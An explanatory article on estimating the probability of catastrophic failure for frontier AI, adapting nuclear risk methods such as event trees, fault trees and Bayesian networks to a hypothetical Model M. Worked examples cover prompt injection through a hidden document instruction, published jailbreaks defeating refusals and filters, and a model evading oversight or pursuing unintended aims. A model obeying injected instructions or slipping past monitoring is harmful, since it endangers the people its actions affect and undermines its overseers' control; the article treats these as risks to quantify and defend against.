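# Estimating the probability of catastrophic failure for a frontier AI system with no failure history

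## What a failure probability means for a system with no predecessors

Estimating the probability of catastrophic failure means putting a number on the chance that a system will cause a precisely defined disaster over a stated period of use. Engineers in the nuclear, aerospace and chemical industries have done this for decades. Developers, auditors and regulators now face the same task for frontier AI systems, which are the most capable general-purpose models together with the tools and software around them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit all call for assessments of large-scale risk but leave the method mostly open. The code of practice under the EU Act requires "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement yet on what that is.

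In older industries, estimates of failure probability usually start from a count of past failures. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) reports that 1,311 standby motor-driven pumps at American nuclear plants failed to start 227 times in 410,593 attempts from 2006 to 2020, or about once in 1,800 attempts. An engineer installing another pump of the same kind therefore has a defensible starting estimate before anyone switches it on.

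A new frontier model has no such tally. In MIRI's December 2025 essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor contrasts the years or decades of plant records that safety engineers normally use with the benchmarks that AI developers have. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI.) Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods also assume analysts can list the ways a system might fail before it does. Even the fault tree, the diagram engineers use to trace a disaster back to combinations of smaller failures, requires such a list, which is hard to complete for a general-purpose model working in open-ended surroundings.

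### Frequency and degree of belief

A failure probability of "1 in 10,000" has no obvious meaning for something that exists only once. The most useful distinction here comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). People had argued for two centuries over whether a probability describes the world or someone's state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick thought both sides were right but were using one word for two ideas. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including trials nobody has run yet, and "probability" for a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is given the evidence they have.

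A degree of belief can still have an exact scale. Kaplan and Garrick define one using a blindfolded draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They call the confidence that the coupon will be number 632 or lower "probability 0.632". Someone who gives a one-off event a probability of 0.632 claims to be equally confident that it will happen. The frequency comes from draws from the basket, so the event itself doesn't have to repeat.

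A failure probability that expresses a belief depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called reaching inside perfectly safe, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Similarly, a developer who has read a model's internal test logs and a regulator who has not can honestly assign different probabilities to the same catastrophe. This does not make the numbers arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same background knowledge must assign the same probability. Real assessors seldom share all their background knowledge and may weigh it differently, so in practice the principle works best as a requirement that whoever gives a probability also gives the evidence behind it.

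A case from geology suggests that an assessor cannot rely on frequencies alone and also needs degrees of belief. At Åknes in Norway, a rockslide of up to 100 million cubic metres threatens the popular tourist site of Geiranger. *On probability in risk analysis of natural disasters* examines the case and finds that the usual frequency reading of probability breaks down where data are this limited. Kaplan and Garrick keep frequencies for single systems by imagining that one power plant runs for millions of years and counting the events. This is a harmless assumption for a turbine that shuts down now and then, but for a new AI model it is less clear what the imagined repetitions would hold fixed. Each repetition might mean releasing the same trained model again or training a new one by the same recipe, and the two could give very different frequencies.

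Risk analysts usually combine the two ideas. They treat the frequency as unknown and spread their belief over its possible values, which Kaplan and Garrick call "probability of frequency". The pump figures are an example. Ma and colleagues report a mean of 5.9 failures per 10,000 starts, with 90% of their belief between 1.1 and 13.8 per 10,000. The mean is slightly above the raw ratio because their analysis allows for differences between plants.

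### Randomness and ignorance

Comparing two coins shows why the spread matters. One is known to be fair. The other comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and nobody knows which kind it is. Each coin has a 50% chance of landing heads on a single toss. But the chance of ten heads in a row is about 0.1% for the fair coin and about 17% for the coin from the bag, because that coin may be one of those that land heads 90% of the time.

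With the fair coin, all the uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes, or aleatory uncertainty. The coin from the bag adds ignorance of the underlying rate, or epistemic uncertainty. A few dozen tosses would remove nearly all of that ignorance, but each outcome would still be just as random. The course notes *RPRA 5. Data Analysis* base this distinction on what an analyst can observe. A typical "model of the world" in the notes is the formula R(t) = exp(−λt), the chance that a component with failure rate λ survives to time t. The analyst can observe failures but not λ, and so needs a separate probability distribution to express what is known about λ.

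The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, further divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. For the coin from the bag, parameter uncertainty is not knowing the coin's bias. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the tosses are independent, and completeness uncertainty covers whatever the analyst left out, such as someone swapping the coin halfway through. Tossing the coin more often mainly reduces the uncertainty about its bias.

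Failure can be uncertain even for a frozen program with no built-in randomness, which does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. Zhao (2026) explains in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that this uncertainty arises because assessors do not know which inputs trigger failures (epistemic uncertainty) or which inputs will turn up in use (aleatory uncertainty). Language models add randomness because they usually generate text partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next.

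### One system, billions of demands

Reliability engineers call each occasion on which a system could fail a demand. For a pump, a demand is an attempt to start. For an AI model it might be one chat session or one task carried out as an agent, meaning a task in which the model takes actions with software tools. Exposure is the total number of demands, or the total time, over which failure could occur. The operational profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that the system meets in real use. Together with the system's behaviour, the profile fixes the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen demand:

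p = Σ P(x) · q(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demands that are of type x, and q(x) is the chance of failure on a demand of that type. In Zhao's simplified version, the software is deterministic and q(x) is either 0 or 1. For a model that samples its answers, q(x) can be anywhere in between.

Suppose the developer of a hypothetical new frontier model, Model M, expects a billion sessions in the first year. If the model gives a customer wrong billing advice in one session out of 10,000, it will fail this way about 100,000 times that year, and the developer can measure the rate precisely, provided that somebody notices the errors. Now suppose that the probability of catastrophic failure is one in ten billion per session. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is almost 10%, but the developer will most likely record none. It would have no catastrophic failures from which to estimate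 the rate until one had happened, when the estimate would be too late to help prevent it.

The billion sessions all run the same model, so their failures are not independent in the way that failures of a billion separate pumps might be. Suppose the assessor believes there is a 1% chance that Model M has a hidden flaw that gives each session a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Assume, for simplicity, that without the flaw there is no chance of catastrophe. The average probability of failure on demand is then 1% of one in a million, or one in 100 million. Over a billion sessions, that average gives ten expected catastrophes, and if the sessions were independent, at least one would be nearly certain. The actual probability of at least one is about 1%, because catastrophe is almost certain if Model M has the flaw and impossible if it does not.

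If 1% of the 1,311 pumps had a hidden flaw, engineers could estimate how common it was from the failures of about 13 pumps. Model M is a sample of one. A billion sessions with it can provide a lot of evidence about how it behaves in similar sessions. But they provide almost none about how often developers produce models with flaws that such sessions don't bring out, so any estimate of that frequency has to rest on a degree of belief.

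### When one demand can stand in for another

Any estimate based on counting failures assumes that past demands resemble future ones. According to Zhao, the simplest calculation requires independent demands drawn from one operational profile, a fixed configuration, a reset between demands, and an accurate way of judging whether each demand ended in failure. Pump starts come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but nuclear analysts still take care to use comparable data. Ma and colleagues keep standby pumps separate from pumps that normally run, and they dropped data from before 2006 so that the results would reflect recent performance. For relief valves, they stopped counting tests and used only real demands, because those better represent how a valve behaves in place.

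The conditions fail more easily for an AI service. An update can change the system itself, in which Zhao includes the standing instructions, filters, document retrieval and request routing as well as the trained model. A developer may alter any of these other parts without announcing a new model. New tools also change the consequences of a failure. A model that could previously only write text may become able to move money, and its earlier sessions contain no demands of that kind.

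A change in users can change the mix of inputs, and therefore the failure rate, even when the system stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew nine questions in ten from the easier set would see about 87% correct answers, while a user of the same model who drew nine in ten from the harder set would see about 59%. Sessions can also depend on one another through stored memory or shared documents, in which case 2,000 responses may provide far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

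Adversaries cause a worse problem because they search for requests that make the system fail instead of drawing them at random from last month's traffic. An input that ordinary users would send once in a billion sessions can therefore become the most common input of the week once someone publishes it. Partly for this reason, Zhao treats reliability as separate from security and holds that a security claim needs its own threat analysis.

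### Bayes' rule

Degrees of belief have to change as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The prior is the assessor's belief in each possible failure rate before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given rate were the true one. Multiplying the two for each rate, and then scaling the results so that they add up to 100%, gives the posterior, the belief after the evidence. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

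P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Suppose an assessor wants to estimate how often Model M, working as an agent, deletes files without permission. To keep the arithmetic short, the assessor considers only three possible rates. The developer then runs 5,000 independent test tasks, representative of real use, and sees one such deletion.

| Possible rate | Prior | Likelihood of one failure in 5,000 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
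|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.034 | 0.007 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.303 | 0.152 | 88% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.048 | 0.014 | 8% |

The highest rate becomes much less likely because it would normally have produced about five deletions. The lowest also becomes less likely, since even one deletion would have been surprising at that rate. The assessor's average estimate, which is also the probability of a deletion on the next task, falls from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 7,800.

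The prior matters a good deal when there are few or no failures to count, and hardly at all when there are hundreds. Ma and colleagues record no failures to open in 44,791 demands on 489 check valves, which let fluid through in one direction only. They estimate the failure probability at about 1 in 90,000 per demand rather than zero, because the standard prior they use has the weight of half a failure before any data arrive. A modest prior like that does little harm for a pump or a valve, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, the choice of prior can determine most of the estimate, and assessors need some basis for it.

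Estimators have four sources of evidence. The first is expert judgement, in which people who understand the system, or understand those who might misuse it, express their knowledge as explicit probabilities. The second is the failure records of comparable systems, either earlier models or other technologies that resemble the new one in some relevant respect. The third is testing and simulation, which show how the model responds to chosen or realistic demands before release. The fourth is operating experience, the record of what happens once the model is in use, including incidents that stopped short of disaster.

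## Stating the event, the exposure and the period

Before an analyst can use this evidence, someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, what part the AI must have played in it, and how much use and what period the estimate covers. Two analysts who make these choices differently can reach estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, even if they agree completely about how the model behaves.

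Jackson and colleagues describe a useful output as the probability that a system exceeds a specific harm threshold within a defined time. Engineers who draw fault trees call the disaster at the top of the diagram the top event, and they must define it before drawing the rest.

### California's definition

A statute is a natural place to look for a ready-made top event. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), "catastrophic risk" means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model "will materially contribute to" either of these harms:

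- "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people"
- property damage or loss of "more than one billion dollars"

The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had done it
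- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis *SB 53*, lists several of these exemptions among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The committee's synopsis shortens the definition to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An estimate based on that synopsis would omit serious injuries and the single-incident rule, and so would be for a different event.

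Even the full definition contains no probability and no period, so an analyst can't tell from it whether a risk of one in a million per year is "material". The law also doesn't define a single incident. If one gang uses a model to take $2,000 from each of a million people, that could be one incident or a million. It is also unclear how large a contribution must be to count as material, and whether to judge the model with its safeguards working or without them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and requires government to check their claims. In practice, each developer therefore settles these questions for itself.

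Some accidents may fall outside California's definition. Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's infusion pumps misreads a unit and 60 patients die. The agent has not helped to build a weapon, attacked a network or escaped anyone's control, and the same mistake by a nurse would not normally be murder. An analyst who wants to include such accidents needs a broader top event.

### Harm per incident and harm per year

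Some analysts estimate expected harm instead of the probability of a catastrophe. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a trillion-dollar disaster has an expected harm of $100 million a year. A thousand frauds that are certain to happen every year and cost $100,000 each have the same expected harm, though none of them is a catastrophe.

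Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, show how much the two measures can differ. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, in crimes that individually never approach $1 billion, so it is irrelevant to a catastrophe estimate. The inputs are largely the researchers' own assumptions, and they use SB 53's $1 billion figure only as a rough benchmark for the annual total.

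### The system and its release

A failure rate can describe the trained model alone or the product that people use. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including tools, interfaces and the software that lets a model work as an agent. Suppose a model without safeguards complies with one dangerous request in 100, and a separate filter normally blocks 99% of dangerous answers. The product then fails once in 10,000 dangerous requests, provided that the filter works as well on answers to the requests that get past the model. But someone who steals the trained model can run it without the filter, so the stolen copy's failure rate is one in 100.

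The release plan matters for the same reason. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers. The factor is below 1 if only vetted customers have access. It can be above 1 if anyone can download the weights, since users can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections. By their figures, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added cybercrime below $1 billion a year. They treat that as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing access scheme achieves it.

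An open release also makes the period harder to set, because the developer can't withdraw the model at the end of the year. Even for a hosted model, the analyst should set one deadline for the model's use and another for the resulting harm, since an attacker might use the model to plan an attack in December and carry it out in March.

### Total and marginal risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.5% if language models reach several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 1.5% is total risk, also called absolute risk. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is marginal risk, which is the risk the new capabilities add.

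Marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. Companies' safety frameworks also differ in how they treat the baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an Amazon threshold that counts help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks describes what the model can do without naming a baseline.

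This choice matters more when each new model raises the baseline risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from a world that already contains the riskiest available models. Suppose twelve models, released one after another, each add 0.1 percentage points to the epidemic risk, raising it from 0.3% to 1.5%. Every developer can report an increase of 0.1 points over the models already on the market, but the last developer would have to report a fivefold increase from all twelve models if the baseline were the world before AI. SB 53's exemption for public information uses something like a pre-AI baseline, because information available only from another foundation model does not qualify.

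GovAI's researchers consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to measure than total risk. They worry about companies that allow themselves to weaken safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* argues that this could raise total risk. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, rejects the concept as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and points out that different projects' risks are correlated because they use similar technology. In the extreme case, this correlation creates an accounting problem. If two companies' models share a flaw and either one would cause the same disaster, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not prevent the disaster.

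For a single model, an analyst can avoid that problem by estimating the probability of a catastrophe to which the model contributes, whether or not another tool could have contributed in the same way. The analyst can also report how much the model increases the probability of catastrophe, and state the baseline used for comparison.

### The specification of Model M

Model M's developer has raised its forecast from a billion sessions in the first year to 10 million a day. The table gives the other choices. The tolerance, the highest probability the developer will accept, is an assumption for this example.

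| Choice | Model M |
|---|---|
| Top event | At least one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or takes more than $1 billion in property |
| One incident | One group's campaign, or one connected chain of actions by the model |
| Part played by the AI | Model M takes a step that the incident needed, or gives help that people use to take one |
| System | The trained model with its tools, filters and monitoring, plus any stolen copy |
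| Release | An agent that the public can use through the developer's servers; weights not public |
| Period | Use from 1 January to 31 December 2027, counting harm that appears by the end of 2028 |
| Exposure | 10 million sessions a day, or 3.65 billion in the year |
| Operational profile | 70% office work, 25% coding, 4.99% research, 0.01% operating critical systems such as power grids and hospital equipment |
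| Figure to estimate | Total risk from incidents involving Model M, with marginal risk reported separately |
| Tolerance | 1 in 10,000 for the year |

The smallest share in the operational profile, 365,000 sessions a year, may matter most. If customers connected Model M to ten times as many critical systems, the risk of an accident in those systems would rise about tenfold, while the total number of sessions would hardly change. Zhao warns that developers' usage records are often thin for such rare groups of tasks, and suggests working with a range of plausible profiles where nobody can defend precise shares.

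### Messages, sessions, tasks and years

To turn the yearly tolerance into an allowance per session, suppose that every session has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe and that sessions are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n sessions is then

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ n · p

where the approximation holds because n · p is small. Setting this to 1 in 10,000 with n = 3.65 billion gives p ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 2.7 in 100 trillion. The table repeats the calculation for other units, assuming 20 messages to a session and five sessions to an average agent task.

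| Unit | Number in the year | Allowance per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 73 billion | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Session | 3.65 billion | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Agent task | 730 million | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Model-year | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

All four rows express the same tolerance, although the first sounds much safer than the last. A probability per message means little unless the reader knows how many messages there will be.

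The unit should also be large enough to contain the failure. An attacker might spread a weapons project over 40 harmless-looking sessions, and a reviewer who judged each session separately would find no failure. Zhao makes a similar point about ordinary service, where settling one billing dispute can take several exchanges. The assessor has to say where a task begins and ends, what the system remembers afterwards, and how to count a task the user abandons.

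Sessions are probably not independent, because they all run the same trained model and can share a hidden flaw, as in the earlier example. A faulty update can also reach all of them at once.

The allowance of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ is still safe when sessions are dependent, because the probability of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the expected number, which is the average chance per session times the number of sessions. But dependence can make the allowance far too strict. If the hidden flaw in that example had a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the average chance per session would be 1 in 10 billion, which is 3,650 times the allowance, but the chance of a catastrophe during the year would be only about 1 in 10,000. It is therefore safer to keep the yearly figure as the target and use the session figure only to restate it.

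### Misuse, accident and misaligned action

Sessions are a poor measure of exposure to misuse, in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. If 200 groups a year seriously tried to use Model M for a mass-casualty attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, the yearly probability of a successful attack would be about 1 in 5,000, twice the tolerance. Another million office workers using the model would add many sessions but barely change that probability.

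A model can also change the number of capable attackers. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that helps them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Once AI agents can run attacks by themselves, even a count of human attackers may understate the exposure. Anterola and colleagues note that the number of attacks could then depend more on the AI's capability than on how many people want to attack.

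For accidents, where the model makes a mistake while trying to do what its user asked, the exposure is the number of tasks in which a mistake could be disastrous. If those are Model M's 365,000 sessions with critical systems, and the developer allocates its whole risk tolerance to accidents, the allowed risk is about 2.7 in 10 billion per session. That is 10,000 times what it would be if the tolerance were spread over all of Model M's sessions.

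Misaligned action means that the model pursues an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended. The number of sessions can be a very misleading measure of exposure here, because every copy of the model would share such a tendency. It might be better to count the chances the model has to do serious harm before anyone could stop it, and to estimate the probability that it has the tendency at all. Some of those chances come before release. SB 53 requires large developers to assess risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so Model M's developer would need a separate estimate for the months before January.

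### Repairing a question

Zhao gives an example of a complete claim for a customer-service model. It specifies the customers, the software version, the unit (one billing-dispute conversation) and the severity of failure that counts. The model is acceptable only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is below 2.5%. The 2.5% limits how often the service may fail, and the 95% is the level of confidence required in the evidence. Questions about catastrophes often lack most of these details.

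Vague questions such as "How likely is Model M to cause widespread economic damage?" occur in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's framework for using the phrase "widespread economic damage" without specifying how much damage, or to how many people or companies. The paper recommends stating a tolerance as a probability and a severity. A better question would be "What is the probability that, during 2027, at least one group uses Model M to write messages for a fraud campaign that takes more than $1 billion from its victims by the end of 2028?"

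"Could Model M help someone make a biological weapon?" has a different fault, because it asks a yes-or-no question about a capability. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a better question, which fixed the harm at more than 100,000 deaths and the year at 2028, and asked forecasters how the risk would change under stated capabilities and safeguards. For Model M, the analyst could ask, "What is the probability that a biological attack in 2027 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people by the end of 2028 if the developer releases Model M as planned, and what is it if the developer holds Model M back while every other model stays available?" The difference between the two answers is Model M's marginal risk against a post-AI baseline.

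## Breaking the event into steps

Nobody can judge directly whether the chance of a catastrophe involving Model M in 2027 is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. It is easier to estimate the smaller events involved, such as how often a filter misses a harmful command or how often an operator notices a fault in time. Risk analysts therefore break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each from whatever evidence exists, and combine the results, a method engineers call probabilistic risk assessment.

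### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree runs forward in time. The analyst picks an initiating event, estimates how often it happens, and asks in turn whether each safeguard works. Every combination of answers is a sequence with its own frequency. As the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, the likelihood of an outcome is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that lead to it.

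Suppose Model M operates a power grid, and 40 times a year it reads a document in which attackers have hidden an instruction to disconnect a substation. Model M follows the instruction 5% of the time. A permission check, which compares each command with a list of rules, misses 2% of the harmful commands that reach it. Operators fail to restore power in time after 10% of the commands the check misses.

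| What happens | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model M ignores the instruction | 40 × 0.95 | 38 |
| Model M obeys, but the check blocks the command | 40 × 0.05 × 0.98 | 1.96 |
| The command goes through, but operators restore power in time | 40 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.036 |
| A long blackout follows | 40 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.004 |

On these invented figures, a long blackout would happen about once in 250 years. If one long blackout in 50 kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, this pathway alone adds 8 in 100,000 a year to the probability of Model M's top event, which is 80% of the developer's tolerance.

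Each percentage is conditional on the steps before it. The 10% has to be the operators' failure rate after a command has got past both the model and the check, which may be higher than their usual failure rate.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. It can break down the permission check's 2% chance of letting a harmful command through, which can happen in two ways. The rules may not cover the command (1.9% of the time), or the check's main server (down 5% of the time) and its backup (down 2% of the time) may both be down, in which case the system lets every command pass.

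The two servers meet at an AND gate because both must fail. If they fail independently, the analyst multiplies 5% by 2% and gets 0.1%. That result and the gap in the rules meet at an OR gate because either is enough. For small probabilities, the analyst can add the two, which gives 2%. The analyst can also use the tree to decide where to spend money. A perfect backup server would prevent only one failure in 20, while better rules could prevent most of them.

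### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) set the pattern for this kind of work. American power reactors of the types it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT used event trees to define thousands of accident paths. They then used fault trees, with data on pumps, pipes, valves and human error, to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Their overall estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

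The study's most useful results concerned seemingly minor events. A sceptical review by Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, credits the study with showing that small leaks of cooling water, human errors and "transients" contribute substantially to the risk. Transients are disturbances that require a reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power. For one of the two reactor types, the largest contributor to core melt was a check valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with by the time of the review. The reviewers complained that the NRC still gave such events too little attention in its research and regulation.

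They criticized the numbers much more heavily. They found the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and they called its error bounds "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some of its failure distributions rested on only a few data points. The team also did not account for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which would tend to make the figure too high.

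The industry disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. A report from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, accepted that the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper comparing the study's predictions with operating experience, cites that report.

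The executive summary did the most damage to the study's reputation. It estimated that, with 100 plants running, the yearly chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 people was one in a million, the same as for a meteorite strike. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it still supported the method and let its staff use the estimates to compare designs.

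Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency's historian Tom Wellock writes that the accident rescued the study, because the commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment.

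Three Mile Island supported the study's ranking of causes more than its overall probability of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors by 1978. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in that time was about 1.5%, and even at the study's upper limit it was only 7.5%. A single accident can't show which figure was right, but it is a reason to trust a tree more for finding weak points than for estimating the total probability.

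### Safeguards that fail together

Lewis and colleagues used their strongest language to criticise the study's handling of common-cause failures, in which a single condition makes several parts fail together. One calculation concerned three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a reactor when they slide into its core. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. But if one rod failure in 100 comes from something that stops all three, they fail together once in a million attempts.

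Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in 2 million, 500 times higher. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind" and recommended giving bounds when the data can't support a single number.

The same problem affects Model M. Suppose its developer puts four safeguards between a would-be weapon maker and a useful answer: account screening, the model's trained refusals, a filter on its output, and monitoring that suspends suspicious users. Each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all four fail together 1 time in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸.

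Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that disables all four:

0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.001

The result is about 100,000 times higher, and the quality of the individual safeguards hardly affects it. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would not help. Theft of the model is one such common cause, since it removes all four safeguards at once. Another could arise if all four safeguards used the same language model to recognise dangerous requests, because a single way of disguising a request could then get past them all.

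A lasting flaw makes the attempts dependent, just as it makes Model M's sessions dependent. If 200 groups try to get past the safeguards in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 1 in 1,000. It would be about 18% if the flaw arose independently at each attempt with the same probability.

The four failure rates don't determine how large the common cause is, because they are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 1 in 100. Engineers often handle this by assuming that some fraction of each component's failures comes from a common cause. In the example, a fraction of one tenth is enough to produce the 1 in 1,000.

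*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents that check one another. Three models read official pages on chemicals and listed the hazard warnings, and a majority vote combined their answers. The best model made no errors in 90 runs, the middle one 7 in 87 and the worst 30 in 90, while the vote was wrong once in 90. Voting protected against the worst model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model. The runs covered only nine chemicals, so the rates are rough.

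A more general limit comes from the software that counts the votes. If it fails on a share v of demands, and the vote goes wrong on a share w of the rest, the whole system fails on a share v + (1 − v)w. Adding agents cannot bring that below v. Similarly, the system of four safeguards around Model M cannot fail less often than the software that routes requests through them.

### Bayesian networks

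A Bayesian network lets the analyst include common causes in the diagram. Each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows run from each node to the nodes it influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

For Model M, a small network might have three nodes. One is whether anyone has published a working jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets the model to ignore its safety training. The assessor thinks there is a 10% chance of this in any given week. Arrows run from that node to the other two, the model's refusals and the output filter.

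| | No published jailbreak (90%) | Published jailbreak (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model M complies with a weapons request | 1% | 50% |
| The filter misses the answer | 1% | 40% |

The chance that the model and the filter both fail is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 2%. An analyst who knew only the average failure rates, 5.9% for the model and 4.9% for the filter, and multiplied them would get 0.29%, about a seventh of the true figure.

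The analyst can also use Bayes' rule to reason backward through the network. If the developer sees Model M comply with a weapons request, the probability that a jailbreak has been published rises from 10% to 85%. The probability that the filter will miss the answer also rises, from 4.9% to 34%, even though nobody has checked the filter yet.

In their paper on thresholds for cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose using such networks to decide when a model's risk becomes unacceptable. They want the network to combine benchmark scores, results from red teams (people who deliberately attack the system), and evidence about how attackers behave. Most developers' thresholds describe a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, but Meta starts from outcomes and threat scenarios, such as large-scale fraud.

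Their worked example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They consider how AI affects the realism, targeting and volume of the messages, how far it automates attacks, and how it helps defenders. A capability threshold would not account for the help to defenders. If better spam filters cancel out better phishing emails, a model can cross the threshold without adding much risk.

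Jackson and colleagues offer a way to build a threshold but do not propose a definitive one. Filling in the probability tables is a practical obstacle, because a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 sets of probabilities unless the analyst simplifies it. For a new AI system, most of these would have to come from judgement.

### Trees for a system without parts

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network, unlike a nuclear reactor, doesn't divide into components with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. The paper compares analysing one to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Analysts can still draw trees of what surrounds the model, including its users, its safeguards and the systems it can reach.

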